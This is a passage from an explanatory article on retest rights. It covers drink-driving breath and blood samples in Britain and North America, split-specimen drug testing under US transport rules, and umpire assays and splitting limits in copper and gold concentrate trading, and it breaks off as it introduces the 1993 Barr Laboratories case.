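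This retest used a different instrument, method and material, so it could expose faults that a second breath sample could not. In April 1984 the government extended it to drivers with readings above 50 for a six-month trial, with both the breath and laboratory results available as evidence (Hansard, 1984). Forensic scientists monitored the results, and the Home Secretary told Parliament that both types of machine were fundamentally acceptable (Hansard, 1985).

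The weakness of the option was the wait for a doctor. *Drink Driving* (2012), the Department for Transport's assessment of the proposed repeal, compared the share of replacement tests that were over the limit in three sets of results. The share was 75% in Surrey in 2004 and 73% in research for an official review in 2009, both from before police stations routinely had resident nurses. In Devon and Cornwall, where nurses could take blood almost immediately, it was 98% in 2012.

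The figures come from different police forces and different years, but delay can explain most of the gap. The department put the average wait at an hour and a half, during which a typical driver's blood alcohol falls by about 22 milligrams. Drink-drivers' blood contains on average about 2,400 times as much alcohol as their breath, so this wait would bring drivers with breath readings of 41 or 42 under the blood limit. If eligible readings were spread evenly from 41 to 50, the delay alone would let a fifth of these drivers pass.

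The Devon and Cornwall figure is also good evidence that the machines are accurate, since a prompt test by another method confirmed nearly all their readings. However, the figure depended partly on an allowance made when charging drivers. *Enforcement Procedures against Drink Drivers and Other Offenders* (2012), the government's consultation paper, explains that about a quarter of offenders have a blood-to-breath ratio below 2,300, which puts them at a disadvantage in a breath test compared with a blood test. Police and prosecutors therefore set the threshold for a charge at 40 micrograms instead of 35, which leaves only about one suspect in 200 at a disadvantage. Drivers don't need to know the law to benefit from this allowance, but they had to ask for the option, and about half of those eligible in Devon and Cornwall did.

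In *Tough new measures to tackle drink drivers* (2012), the government called the option a loophole for people who wanted time to sober up. It also wanted police to use evidential breath machines at the roadside, which would save little time if drivers could still insist on a blood test at a station. The right ended on 10 April 2015, though police kept their own power to require blood or urine (Road Safety GB, *Changes to drink and drug driving laws come into effect*, 2015).

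The government had a strong case against delayed tests, but its case against prompt ones was mainly about cost. At the department's average of £253 a test, finding the one driver in 50 who passes costs about £12,600. That is a lot to spend on each reversal, but a wrongly convicted driver can lose a licence and a job.

British police still take blood when a suspect cannot give breath for medical reasons, or when they have no reliable machine. Under the Road Traffic Offenders Act 1988, if the suspect asks for part of the specimen when it is taken, the prosecution can use its result only if someone divided the specimen at that time and the suspect received the other part. Both parts contain blood from the same moment, so a private laboratory can test one later without the suspect's falling alcohol level affecting the result, provided that the blood keeps properly. Any contamination from an alcohol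 swab would be in both parts. Most suspects do not have this option because police test their breath instead.

### Breath that nobody keeps

American drivers have argued that police should have to preserve samples of their breath. In *California v. Trombetta* (1984), the US Supreme Court considered the cases of four motorists who had tested well above 0.10%, the level at which California then presumed intoxication. The machine, an Omicron Intoxilyzer, had analysed two breaths from each motorist and purged itself with clean air. The two results had to be within 0.02 percentage points of each other, the same margin as Canada's.

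California had approved a kit that could trap breath in three chambers of a metal tube for a laboratory to analyse later. The driver had to blow into the kit separately, so it would have preserved a second sample, not part of the breath that the Intoxilyzer had tested. The state's lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that only San Bernardino County had ever used the kit continuously, according to the argument transcript.

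The justices unanimously held that the Constitution did not require police to preserve breath samples. A state must keep evidence only if the evidence had apparent value to the defence before it was destroyed and the defendant cannot reasonably obtain anything comparable. The justices thought it extremely unlikely that preserved samples would have cleared these drivers. A driver could also inspect the machine and its weekly calibration results, or cross-examine the officer. The parties had identified dieting and nearby radio transmitters as possible sources of interference, and a driver could give evidence of either.

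The ruling is convincing about typical cases but less so about unusual ones. The justices relied on official approval of the Intoxilyzer, but approval of a model is weak evidence that a particular machine worked on a particular night. A weekly calibration might miss a brief fault, and a driver may not know that a transmitter was nearby.

California let suspects choose a blood or urine test, and the state automatically kept those samples. The justices refused to hold this option against the four drivers because police had not told them about the difference. Justice O'Connor, concurring, replied that people are presumed to know their rights. By then, California had passed a law requiring officers to tell suspects that only blood and urine samples would be kept. Its current Vehicle Code goes further, requiring officers to tell a driver who chooses breath that the machine keeps no sample, and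 to offer a blood or urine sample that the state will retain at no cost to the driver. The breath result remains admissible even if an officer forgets to do this.

### Larry Youngblood

The Supreme Court narrowed the duty to preserve evidence further in *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988). A jury had convicted Larry Youngblood of sexually assaulting a ten-year-old boy, largely because the boy identified him. Police had failed to refrigerate the boy's clothing, and their tests on the stains revealed nothing about the attacker. Experts testified that timely tests on properly stored material might have cleared Youngblood.

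The majority held that losing potentially useful evidence violates the Constitution only if the defendant can show that the police acted in bad faith. They added that police have no constitutional duty to perform any particular test, and gave the example of a drink-driving case in which officers never use a breathalyser. A driver can rarely prove bad faith when police routinely discard breath samples, so the rule gives them little reason to stop.

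Justice Stevens agreed that Youngblood should lose but thought the rule too broad. The trial judge had told jurors they could hold the loss of evidence against the state, but they convicted him anyway. Stevens took this as a sign that the lost evidence was very unlikely to have helped Youngblood.

That inference proved wrong. In 2000 the police tested the degraded evidence with newer DNA technology, and the result cleared Youngblood, according to the Innocence Project's *Larry Youngblood*. The DNA profile matched Walter Cruise, who was convicted of the crime in 2002. Youngblood benefited from a method developed after his trial because some of the material had survived, but later methods cannot help a driver whose breath sample the police have discarded.

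### A blood test at night

States can give drivers more protection than the Constitution requires. New Hampshire's highest court held in 1982 that police who chose a breath test had to preserve a second sample. When legislators asked whether they could abolish this duty, three of the court's five justices said no in *In Re Opinion of Justices* (2010). The majority objected to letting police, who chose which test to use, pick the only one that left the driver nothing to retest.

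The other two justices thought that better machines had made it unnecessary to preserve breath samples. They cited an Arizona court's finding that the newer Intoxilyzer was more accurate than the methods for analysing stored breath.

*An Act relative to additional tests to determine alcohol concentration* (2016) ended New Hampshire's requirement to preserve breath samples, effective 1 January 2017, because suitable machines were no longer available. The New Hampshire General Court, the state's legislature, found that production of the state's old machine had stopped in 2013, that essential parts had run out and that no modern model could capture breath. New Hampshire had been the only place in the world still using that machine to preserve samples.

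New Hampshire drivers now have a right to an independent blood test at their own expense. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Additional Tests*, drivers receive a list of nearby people and places that offer to draw and test blood and should have a reasonable chance of doing so within two hours of the breath test. The police do not have to release a driver, but they must let a qualified person take the blood in custody. If nobody comes, the breath result is still admissible.

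If someone does come and the blood taken at 3 a.m. contains 0.06%, the driver has gained very little. At the usual range of elimination rates, the level at 1 a.m. was between 0.08% and 0.11%, which is consistent with the machine's reading. A blood result of 0.02% would be much more useful, because it would put the earlier level between 0.04% and 0.07%. A late blood test can therefore reveal a large error in a breath reading, but not the small error that a driver just over the limit needs to show.

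The majority in 2010 feared that the right to timely independent testing was "merely illusory" for a suspect who had to find a technician from custody at any hour. In 2016 legislators added the contact list and the right to have blood taken in custody, which partly answer that objection. But a detained and possibly drunk driver still has to telephone strangers in the middle of the night and pay whoever agrees to come. Vermont's law, which the New Hampshire majority cited as a contrast, is more practical because police must arrange the blood draw and a state agency keeps the sample.

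### Maintenance records in Canada

A driver with no preserved breath sample and no prompt blood test has to rely on records to contest the reading. In *R. v. Gubbins* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada limited the records that prosecutors have to hand over. One of the two drivers in the case, Vallentgoed, had learned that the machine used in his test was sent for repair the day after he was charged and twice in the previous four months. His lawyer asked for details of the repairs, and the prosecution refused.

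The majority held that maintenance records belong to third parties, such as the contractors who service the machines, so a driver can obtain them only by showing a court that they are likely to be relevant. It reasoned that the records show whether someone maintained a machine properly, not whether it worked on a given day. The machine's self-tests from the time of the breath test help show whether it was working then, and prosecutors had already disclosed them. The court upheld Vallentgoed's conviction and ordered a new trial for the other driver, Gubbins.

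The self-tests are more relevant than a service history, but they would not necessarily reveal an intermittent fault. The records at issue list repairs, replaced parts and software updates, according to York University's *R v Gubbins Introduces Evidentiary Hurdles* (2018). Three repairs in about four months are a fair reason to look for an intermittent fault. It is also hard to show that records are relevant without seeing them. In *Maintenance records of breathalyzer machines are subject to third-party disclosure regime* (Raymer, 2018), defence lawyer Lisa Jørgensen objects that the ruling shifts the burden to defendants, who have far more limited means than the state.

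In *Trombetta*, the US Supreme Court accepted the destruction of breath samples partly because drivers could examine the machine and its calibration data. Under *Gubbins*, Canadian drivers get the data from their own test but have to argue for access to the machine's repair history. The Supreme Court of Canada was still citing *Gubbins* in November 2025, in *R. v. Rousselle*.

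## How do US workplace rules use the second half of a specimen?

American truck drivers, pilots, train crews and other transport workers in safety-sensitive jobs take about 7.2 million drug tests a year. For a urine test, the collector divides the specimen between two bottles, and a worker whose first bottle tests positive can have a different laboratory test the second. The first test counts as positive only if the drug reaches a set concentration, called the cutoff, but the second laboratory can confirm the result by detecting any amount of the drug.

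Congress required split samples in the Omnibus Transportation Employee Testing Act of 1991. The procedures are in Title 49, Part 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and Subpart H deals with the second bottle. The rules cover about 6.7 million workers, according to the 2023 edition of the Department of Transportation's *Supporting Statement 49 CFR Part 40*, a filing on the paperwork the rules create.

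### From the cup to the second laboratory

The collector pours at least 30 millilitres of urine into bottle A and at least 15 into bottle B, then seals both. The worker initials the seals to certify that the urine is theirs, and both bottles go in the same bag to one laboratory certified by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Staff screen bottle A and, if the screen is positive, run a more specific confirmation test. Each test has its own cutoff. For the main compound the body makes from marijuana, the cutoffs are 50 nanograms per millilitre in the screen and 15 in the confirmation.

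The laboratory sends its results to a medical review officer, a physician who checks them and asks the worker about medical explanations such as a prescription. Employers normally may not take the worker off duty before the officer has finished. Once the officer verifies a positive result, the employer must immediately remove the worker from safety-sensitive duties, without waiting for a test of bottle B.

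Under the Department of Transportation's *DOT Rule 49 CFR Part 40 Section 40.171*, the worker has 72 hours from hearing the verified result to request a test of bottle B, and a telephone call is enough. The officer must accept a late request if, for example, a serious injury prevented the worker from calling or nobody answered the officer's telephone. After a request, the officer immediately writes to the first laboratory, which forwards bottle B to a second certified laboratory. This is a stronger arrangement than in sport, where one laboratory normally analyses both bottles. The second laboratory does not learn the worker's name, but it does know which drug to look for. It reports only to the officer, by ticking a box marked "Reconfirmed" or "Failed to Reconfirm".

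The employer must make sure the second half of the specimen is tested, even if the worker can't pay. The employer may later recover some or all of the cost under company policy or a union agreement, according to *Process and Payment for Split Specimen Test* (2015), an answer from the FMCSA, the federal agency that regulates trucking. The regulations don't specify who ultimately pays.

### A retest without a cutoff

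The central rule, in the Department of Transportation's *DOT Rule 49 CFR Part 40 Section 40.177*, requires the second laboratory to test for the drug "without regard to the cutoff concentrations". Congress requires the department to follow HHS's laboratory science, and HHS's guidelines have given the reason for the rule: some drugs and their breakdown products deteriorate or are lost while a specimen is frozen or stored. If the retest used a cutoff, a correct positive result could be overturned because bottle B had spent a few weeks in a freezer.

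The cutoff for the marijuana compound is 15 nanograms per millilitre. Suppose the first laboratory's confirmation test finds 16 in bottle A, and the second laboratory later finds 13 in bottle B. The urine may have contained 16 and lost some of the compound in storage, in which case the worker was over the limit. Or it may have contained 14 all along, with the first laboratory reading slightly high and the second slightly low, in which case the worker should have passed. The second laboratory ticks "Reconfirmed" in both cases, as it would for any lower amount that it could reliably identify.

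The retest therefore checks the identity of the drug and gives almost no protection against an error in the measured amount. If bottle B also had to exceed the cutoff, a second independent test would cut a one-in-20 risk of a wrongful positive to one in 400. Under Part 40 the risk stays at about one in 20, because the drug is in the bottle. Lowering the cutoff for bottle B to allow for the expected loss would have kept some of that protection.

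This matters less for marijuana, since a worker whose result is 14 has very probably used it. It could matter a great deal for morphine, which can also come from poppy seeds. HHS raised the morphine cutoff in the 1990s largely to keep people who had eaten poppy seeds from testing positive. For morphine, a physician's judgement protects the worker better than bottle B does, because Part 40 requires the medical review officer to find clinical evidence of misuse before verifying a positive below 15,000 nanograms per millilitre that shows no sign of heroin's own marker.

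The rules are stricter about "substituted" specimens, which contain so little creatinine, a normal waste product, that laboratories do not accept them as human urine. Submitting one counts as a refusal to test. If the worker disputes the finding, the second laboratory must apply the original criteria, so a small difference between the two measurements can overturn it.

### What happens after the second result

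The Department of Transportation's *DOT Rule 49 CFR Part 40 Section 40.187* sets out the consequences:

| Report on bottle B | Effect on the worker's result | New collection under observation |
|---|---|---|
| Drug or tampering reconfirmed | Final | No |
| Only some of several findings reconfirmed | Employer acts on those alone | No |
| Nothing reconfirmed, no other problem with bottle B | Cancelled | Usually not |
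| Nothing reconfirmed, bottle B invalid | Cancelled | Yes |
| Nothing reconfirmed, bottle B adulterated or substituted | Refusal to test, unless there is a medical explanation or a test of bottle A does not bear it out | No |
| Bottle B missing, or no laboratory able to test it | Cancelled | Yes |

A cancelled test is neither positive nor negative. The employer may not treat it as a failed test, but an applicant who needs a negative result before starting work must be tested again. The medical review officer must also report the second specimen's failure to reconfirm the result to the department's Office of Drug and Alcohol Policy and Compliance. The report form identifies both laboratories, which would help the office notice if the same laboratory was involved repeatedly.

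The "usually not" in the table has two exceptions. The worker must give a new specimen if bottle A was invalid as well as positive, or if the dispute was about substitution and the creatinine in bottle B was between 2 and 5 milligrams per decilitre, which is low but above the limit for a substituted specimen. In an observed collection, someone watches the urine leave the worker's body, and the worker is told only immediately beforehand.

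If the second laboratory finds an adulterant instead of the drug, the worker has 72 hours to demand a test of bottle A for the adulterant. If that test does not find it, the officer cancels the result.

A laboratory that cannot find the drug must run validity tests to learn why. For example, a chemical added to the urine may have kept destroying the drug after the first test. The laboratory may also send the specimen to a third laboratory for another test. A worker whose positive was reconfirmed has no right to a third test, so the extra checks can only support the original finding.

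A worker can't have the split specimen tested after an invalid result. The laboratory reports a result as invalid when it can't obtain a reliable answer, for instance because something in the urine interferes with the analysis. It has not found a drug or proved tampering, so a second laboratory has nothing to reconfirm. The officer cancels the test and, if the worker has no acceptable medical explanation, orders an observed collection. That is a sensible remedy for an unreadable specimen, but the worker must undergo it without being able to check whether the first laboratory caused the problem. The Department of Transportation's *PRA Cost Indicator Worksheet* puts unsuitable specimens at about 0.23% of the total, or roughly 16,500 a year.

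### How often bottle B fails to reconfirm

Unlike the sports bodies, the American regulator publishes a count of failures. It estimates the number of requests in the same filings:

| Year of filing | Estimated requests a year | Failures for a drug | Failures for tampering | Failures as a share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 4,970 | 33 | 6 | 0.8% |
| 2020 | 7,206 | 34 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 11,932 | 70 | 8 | 0.7% |

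The failures in the last row are annual averages for 2020 to 2022. The numbers of requests are much less certain, because in all three filings the Department of Transportation estimated them as 7% of a larger total. In 2017 and 2020, that total was the number of positives that medical review officers had verified. In 2023, it was 170,450, which the department described as verified results, although the accompanying statement gave only 89,351 verified positives. The larger figure is suspiciously close to the 169,290 positives that laboratories reported before physicians reviewed them. Using 89,351 would have given about 6,250 requests and a failure rate of 1.2%.

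The rate is therefore probably around 1%, and it may have risen. Reported failures doubled between the last two filings, and the department's only explanation is that it changed its estimate.

The filings also do not break the failures down by cause. The reasons listed on the Department of Transportation's *Split Specimen Cancellation Notification*, the form that officers fill in, include that the second laboratory did not find the drug, that the specimen did not meet the criteria for tampering, and that the specimen was invalid. As in sport, the second laboratory may fail to find a drug because of a mistake with the first bottle or because the drug decayed in the second, and these records do not show which happened.

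A rate this low is good evidence that certified laboratories seldom report a drug that isn't there. It is very weak evidence about the accuracy of readings near the cutoff, because the retest doesn't apply the cutoff. The rate also includes only workers who request a retest. If bottle B failed to confirm the first result just as often for the 93% who don't, about 1,000 more results a year would be cancelled. The true number is probably lower, because workers who know they took nothing have the most reason to request a retest.

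### Objections from workers and employers

The Department of Transportation's *DOT Rule 49 CFR Part 40 Section 40.171 Q&A* (2002) allows only the employee to request a test of the split specimen, because the specimen exists to give the employee "due process". Neither a union nor an employer can ask on the employee's behalf. This restriction protects a worker from an employer who wants another test, but due process is a weaker reason for turning away a union that the worker has asked to help. Workers' representatives might reasonably want to make the request themselves, since 72 hours is short for someone who has just lost their duties.

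The same document allows the second laboratory to belong to the same company as the first. If a firm's Dallas laboratory tested bottle A, its Chicago laboratory may test bottle B, because HHS certifies each site separately. Certification covers each site's competence, but two sites that share suppliers, software and written procedures can still make the same error. The choice of laboratories has also narrowed, from the 34 the department counted in its 2017 filing to 19 in 2023.

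Testing the second bottle is less useful to a worker who believes the collector confused two people's urine, because both bottles came from the same cup. A DNA test could show whose urine it was, but the Department of Transportation's *DOT Rule 49 CFR Part 40 Section 40.153* requires the medical review officer to tell workers that such tests are not authorised. Their main protection is the chance to check the bottles before initialling the seals.

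Observed collections have drawn the strongest opposition. In *BNSF Railway v. Department of Transportation* (2009), a railway and several unions challenged a rule requiring them for workers returning to duty after a violation. A federal appeals court upheld the rule, reasoning that people had begun using devices that deliver clean urine and that these workers had less claim to privacy because they had already broken the drug rules. The second reason does not apply to a worker asked for a new specimen because a laboratory lost bottle B. A clean result weeks later also does not show that the first result was wrong, because traces of cocaine, for example, usually leave urine within days.

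### Oral fluid and the missing laboratories

Since June 2023, Part 40 has allowed employers to test oral fluid, mostly saliva, instead of urine. The collector takes it in full view, so cheating is harder and nobody has to watch the worker urinate. But employers could not start using it until HHS certified two laboratories, one for each half of the specimen, because workers have a right to a retest. When the Department of Transportation's *Procedures for Transportation Workplace Drug and Alcohol Testing Programs* (2026) appeared in May 2026, HHS had not certified any.

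The delay made part of the 2023 rule impossible to obey. That part required an oral-fluid test in some cases where a worker had to give a specimen under observation, such as when the collection site could not find an observer of the same sex. From 10 June 2026, collectors must take observed urine specimens in those cases until oral-fluid testing is available.

Airlines for America, an industry group, asked for 18 months to prepare once two laboratories exist, instead of the year the department had proposed. It wanted time to train staff nationwide and find supplies. The department agreed, but employers must start earlier if they are ready. Airlines generally may not send specimens abroad, so for them both laboratories must be in the United States. Three other commenters doubted the accuracy of oral-fluid tests, which detect drugs for a shorter time after use. The department replied that their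 concern was outside the scope of the rule and that employers could usually choose which kind of specimen to take.

In September 2025 the Department of Transportation also proposed testing for fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, and for norfentanyl, which the body makes from it.

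## How do buyers and sellers settle rival metal assays?

In the metal trade, both sides test from the start and either can usually call in an umpire, whereas under the US transport rules only the worker may request a test of the second bottle. Mines sell much of their copper as concentrate, which is finely ground ore with most of the waste rock removed. The price depends on how much metal the concentrate contains. An assay, or chemical analysis, measures that amount rather than giving a pass or fail, so the seller hopes for a high result and the buyer for a low one.

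### Sampling and exchange

A copper contract in Law Insider, an online library of agreements, sets out a typical procedure. Staff weigh and sample the concentrate at the port of discharge or at the smelter. Both sides choose the supervisor and share the cost, and the seller can send its own representative to watch. Staff divide the sample from each lot of about 500 wet tonnes into nine parts: two for the seller, two for the buyer, two for the smelter and three in reserve. The seller or its agent keeps two of the reserve parts under seal.

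The buyer and seller have their parts of the sample assayed separately and exchange results simultaneously, lot by lot, on an agreed date. A side that fails to send its results must accept the other's, so it gains nothing by stalling. Gold Resource Corporation's contracts, in Law Insider's *Common use of ASSAYING Clause in Contracts*, are less strict, giving the late party 15 days to respond after a notice and still letting it object to fraud or an obvious error.

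The mining company Solaris Resources has a more recent copper contract, dated 11 December 2023 in Law Insider's *Solaris Resources Inc. Sample Contracts*. According to Law Insider's *Common use of Method for Determining Final Analysis Clause in Contracts*, the contract requires the exchange within 45 days after the samples are sealed, by courier or password-protected email. Each side must also share an original certificate signed by its laboratory's chief chemist.

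### Splitting limits and umpires

If the two results differ by no more than the splitting limit set in the contract, the buyer and seller settle on the average. For copper, this limit is 0.20 percentage points in the Solaris contract, 0.3 in a Freeport-McMoRan contract on Law Insider and 0.5 in a Gold Resource contract.

A wider gap can lead to an umpire assay. Some contracts send the lot to an umpire automatically. Under others, collected in Law Insider's *Designation of Umpire Sample Clauses*, either side may refer it, and if neither does so within 10 or 20 days, the average of the two assays applies. The contract for lead concentrate from the Cerro Los Gatos mine, also on Law Insider, requires the parties to try to settle first. They may well prefer to split the difference, because an umpire assay takes time and money.

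The umpire is usually one of several laboratories named in advance in the contract. Some contracts exclude any laboratory that already does assays for either side. The parties use the laboratories in rotation, by lot or by shipment. This stops either party from always choosing the umpire whose results tend to suit it, and limits the effect if one umpire's instruments read high or low.

The umpire analyses a sealed reserve part of the sample. The party whose result is further from the umpire's pays the fee, or both share it if their results are equally far away. The umpire's result is not always the final one. Datamine's *Assay Rules* lists the settlement rules that its mining software supports, which include using the umpire's result, the middle of the three results, whichever party's result is closer to the umpire's, or the average of that closer result and the umpire's.

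Some metal contracts give the two sides different rights. In Umicore's *Guidelines for Resolving Refining Settlement Discrepancies* (2024), the refiner takes all the samples and only the customer can request an umpire. The customer's position is closer to that of a food business disputing an official result, although the customer can still arrange a simultaneous exchange of assays if Umicore agrees.

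### A cargo of copper concentrate

Suppose, for simplicity, that the parties treat a cargo of 10,000 dry tonnes of concentrate as one lot. The seller finds 28.40% copper and the buyer 28.05%. The 0.35-point gap exceeds a limit of 0.20, so they send a reserve part to the umpire, who finds 28.15%. The seller pays the umpire's fee because its result is 0.25 points from the umpire's, while the buyer's is 0.10 points away.

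| Settlement rule | Agreed copper content | Copper in the cargo |
|---|---|---|
| Average of seller and buyer | 28.225% | 2,822.5 tonnes |
| Umpire's result | 28.15% | 2,815 tonnes |
| Middle of the three | 28.15% | 2,815 tonnes |
| Average of umpire and nearer party | 28.10% | 2,810 tonnes |
| Party's result closest to the umpire's | 28.05% | 2,805 tonnes |

On this cargo, every 0.10 points is 10 tonnes of copper. The Mongolian Stock Exchange's *Trading Advertisement for Forward Contract of Mining Products* (2026) set an opening price of $3,005.92 per dry tonne for concentrate with 22.35% copper, or roughly $13,000 per tonne of copper after allowing for a little silver. At that price, 10 tonnes would be worth about $130,000.

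The seller would have done best by persuading the buyer to split the difference. By going to the umpire instead, the seller lost 7.5 tonnes, worth about $100,000, under the middle rule. The nine-part and Cerro Los Gatos contracts average the umpire's assay with the nearer party's, and under that rule the seller lost 12.5 tonnes.

That averaging rule can also turn a tiny difference in the umpire's result into a large sum. An umpire's result of 28.22% would have been nearer the buyer's and led to a settlement of 28.135%, while 28.23% would have been nearer the seller's and led to 28.315%. That change of 0.01 points would have moved 18 tonnes of copper, worth over $230,000, from one side to the other, compared with one tonne under the middle rule.

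### What a party gains by shading its result

Esbensen and Vogel (2023), in *Unsubstantiated complacency re. the "assay exchange" paradigm*, point out that a party can in practice submit any figure it likes. They think the umpire's fee makes heavy punishment nearly certain for anyone who tries to skew the result. This seems too confident when the amounts are small.

When the two results are within the splitting limit, a seller who adds 0.10 points to its result raises the average by 0.05 points, or 5 tonnes of copper on the cargo above. If the gap between two honest results has a standard deviation of 0.10 points, half the splitting limit, it would exceed the limit about 5% of the time. Adding 0.10 points to the seller's result would raise that to 16%, and the seller would be credited with the extra 5 tonnes in the other 84% of cases. A limit that is loose relative to the laboratories' precision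 leaves more room to inflate results. If the laboratories were twice as precise and the limit stayed the same, the inflated result would breach the limit only about 2% of the time.

If the buyer also takes 0.10 points off its result, the two adjustments cancel in the average. But the expected gap is then 0.20 points, so half of all exchanges exceed the limit. Both sides would be better off if neither adjusted its result, but each loses money if it is the only honest one.

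Simultaneous exchange matters because a seller who already knew the buyer's result could shade its own with almost no risk. If the buyer had found 28.05%, the seller could report 28.25%, exactly at the limit, and settle at 28.15% without an umpire. In the example, that is the same settlement as under the middle rule, but without the fee. When both sides report at once, the seller has to guess how high it can report without exceeding the limit.

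Repeated exchanges also reveal whether one side consistently shades its results. A cargo of 10,000 tonnes has about 20 lots, and if their errors are independent, the average gap across those lots has a standard error of about 0.02 points. A seller who added 0.10 points to every lot would stand out after one cargo. The buyer still couldn't tell whether the seller was cheating or had a badly calibrated instrument, though umpire results would help to show whose figures were off. Signed certificates also make cheating riskier, because someone at the laboratory has to sign for a false number.

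Once a lot goes to the umpire, the settlement rules have quite different effects. Suppose the umpire finds 28.25%, the buyer 28.05% and the seller, honestly, 28.40%. The middle rule gives 28.25%, and it would still give 28.25% if the seller had inflated its result to 28.50%. The exaggeration makes no difference in this case, but it can raise the settlement if the umpire's result is higher than the seller's honest one. The fee is therefore the seller's only reason not to exaggerate.

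People answer honestly under a middle-value rule when each wants the outcome to be as close as possible to their own view, as when committee members choose a budget. Metal traders differ because a seller always prefers a higher figure. The rule therefore protects the settlement from exaggeration but does not discourage traders from exaggerating.

The rule that averages the umpire with the nearer party is harsher. In the same case, the honest seller is nearer to the umpire and settles at 28.325%. The seller who reports 28.50% is further from the umpire than the buyer is and settles at 28.15%, losing 17.5 tonnes of copper and paying the fee. This deters large exaggerations. Small ones can still be profitable, because a seller who reported 28.44% would remain the nearer party and settle at 28.345%.

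Taking whichever party's result is closer to the umpire's is a form of final-offer arbitration, in which the arbitrator must choose one side's proposal. The nine-part copper contract uses final-offer arbitration for some other disputes, such as who should supervise the weighing. A referee picks one of the two written positions, and the losing side normally pays.

A simple model shows how far this restrains the parties. Assume that both expect the umpire's result to be normally distributed around the same value, with standard deviation *τ*, and that every lot goes to the umpire. Let *s* be the seller's report, *b* the buyer's, and *f* the probability density of the umpire's result at the midpoint between them. If the seller raises its report by a small amount *ε*, it gains *ε* in the half of cases that it wins. But the midpoint also rises by *ε*/2, so the seller loses an extra *fε*/2 of the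 cases, and each loss costs it *s* − *b*. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* − *b* = 1/*f* ≈ 2.5*τ*.

Each side therefore reports a figure about 1.25*τ* away from what it expects. With a *τ* of 0.07 points, that is about 0.09 points, so final-offer arbitration limits shading but does not end it. Charging the loser a fee narrows the gap between the reports by the fee's value in copper. Under the same assumptions and without a fee, averaging the umpire's result with the nearer party's limits shading slightly less, to about 1.4*τ* per side.

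Some traders avoid rival assays by having only one. In the Mongolian contract, an independent inspector does the analysis, and both sides accept the result and split the cost equally. Neither side can skew the result in its own reporting, but there is no second assay to reveal a mistake by the inspector. The inspector does keep two parts of each sample for a possible umpire analysis.

### Limits that ignore the laboratory

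A splitting limit should depend on how closely two competent laboratories can be expected to agree. In *Deleterious Metals & Their Impact on Splitting Limits & Assay Exchanges*, a 2021 talk at a London Bullion Market Association (LBMA) conference, Murray of the refiner Asahi says the limit has almost become a commercial term, which the parties often bargain over with very little thought for what the analysis can achieve.

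Murray recommends checking a proposed limit with a formula from a 2015 paper by Forrest, Hinds and Theron. It rearranges Student's *t*-test, a standard test of whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain:

limit = *t* × *S* × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂).

Here *S* is the standard deviation of repeated assays, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of repeats at the two laboratories, and *t* comes from a statistical table. With four repeats at each laboratory and the usual 95% confidence level, the limit is about 1.7 times *S*.

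Murray compared gold from two mines with the same owner. Both mines sent Asahi material with about 80% gold and had a splitting limit of 0.10%. One mine's material also contained 3% arsenic and 0.65% lead, and its repeated assays varied seven times as much as the other's.

| | High arsenic and lead | Low arsenic and lead |
|---|---|---|
| Lots sent to the umpire at the 0.10% limit | 27% | 5% |
| Limit from the formula | 0.32% | 0.064% |
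| Lots that would go to the umpire at that limit | 8% | 12% |
| Umpire assays that Asahi won | 80% | 86% |

The common limit was too tight for the first mine, where ordinary scatter sent many lots to the umpire, and probably too loose for the second. The formula is only a guide, because it assumes that the laboratories are equally precise and that neither reads high or low, which Murray accepts is unrealistic. If the calculation used the 95% level, scatter alone would send about 5% of lots to the umpire, so the 8% and 12% suggest that the laboratories also differed in other ways.

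Asahi's success with the umpires supports the same conclusion. If its laboratory and the mines' were equally good, it should have won about half the time. Murray attributes its higher success rate to the refiner's greater resources, specialisation and experience. Asahi also ran extra assays on 80% of the high-arsenic lots. The figures come from one refiner's employee and could partly reflect errors that Asahi and the umpires share, but Murray's explanation is plausible. It means that the party with the less precise laboratory usually pays the fee, even when that party is honest. A small mine that expects to lose four umpire assays out of five may reasonably settle for less than its metal is worth.

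The Solaris contract offers some protection against a badly chosen limit. The parties must review the limits from time to time, and either party can ask for a change if the limits do not suit the material. If the other party refuses, the one that asked can take the matter to referees.

### Three assays of one sample

Esbensen and Vogel object mainly that the exchange checks only the laboratories. As with a ground sample of nuts, all three laboratories analyse parts of one original sample, so they can agree closely on a figure that is wrong for the whole cargo.

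In LBMA's *Variances in Metal Accounting* (2017), metallurgical consultant Peter Gaylard estimated these other errors for a daily shipment of platinum concentrate worth $550,000. The splitting limits allowed a difference of about 6.4% of the value, or $35,000. Gaylard put the error from sampling and preparation at 5%, from moisture at 1% and from weighing at 0.5%. Adding the squares of all four figures and taking the square root gives 8.2%, or about $45,000.

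If the splitting limits are a fair measure of laboratory error, as Gaylard assumes, about 39% of the variance comes from steps before the assay. Two laboratories testing the same sample share nearly all of the error from those steps. Averaging their results would reduce the total error from 8.2% to 6.8%, and further assays of the same sample could not bring it below 5.1%.

Esbensen and Vogel propose a clause that requires representative sampling at every stage, with full records. They expect this one sentence to solve all the problems with the exchange. That is too optimistic, because even a well-taken sample differs a little from the cargo. Vogel works for Alfred H. Knight, an inspection company that Umicore lists as an approved umpire. But they are right to put representative sampling first for a shipment like Gaylard's.

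## Can a passing result be retested?

Most rights to a retest belong to the party that failed, though in the metal trade either side can challenge an assay. Often nobody can demand a retest of a pass. Retesting only failures makes bad products, as well as good ones, more likely to pass. If a borderline product fails any single test half the time and a pass replaces a fail, allowing one retest cuts its chance of failing to 25%. Allowing three cuts it to about 6%, because the product has to fail all four tests.

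Those figures are for tests with independent errors. If half of the error variance is shared (ρ = 0.5), the borderline product fails 33% of the time with one retest and 20% with three.

Much worse products can also get through if retesting continues. A product with a 90% chance of failing each independent test will pass at least once 34% of the time if three retests are allowed, and 69% of the time if ten are. Athletes can't exploit this because they have only one B bottle, and an importer at a UK port gets only one portion of the sample. Drug manufacturers test their own products and have a whole batch to draw on, so they could keep retesting.

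### Barr Laboratories

In 1992 the US government sued the drug manufacturer Barr Laboratories on behalf of the FDA. One of its many complaints was that Barr dismissed failing results as laboratory errors whenever later tests passed. Judge Wolin of the US District Court for the District of New Jersey decided the case, *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*, in February 1993 and rejected both sides' rules for handling a failed test.

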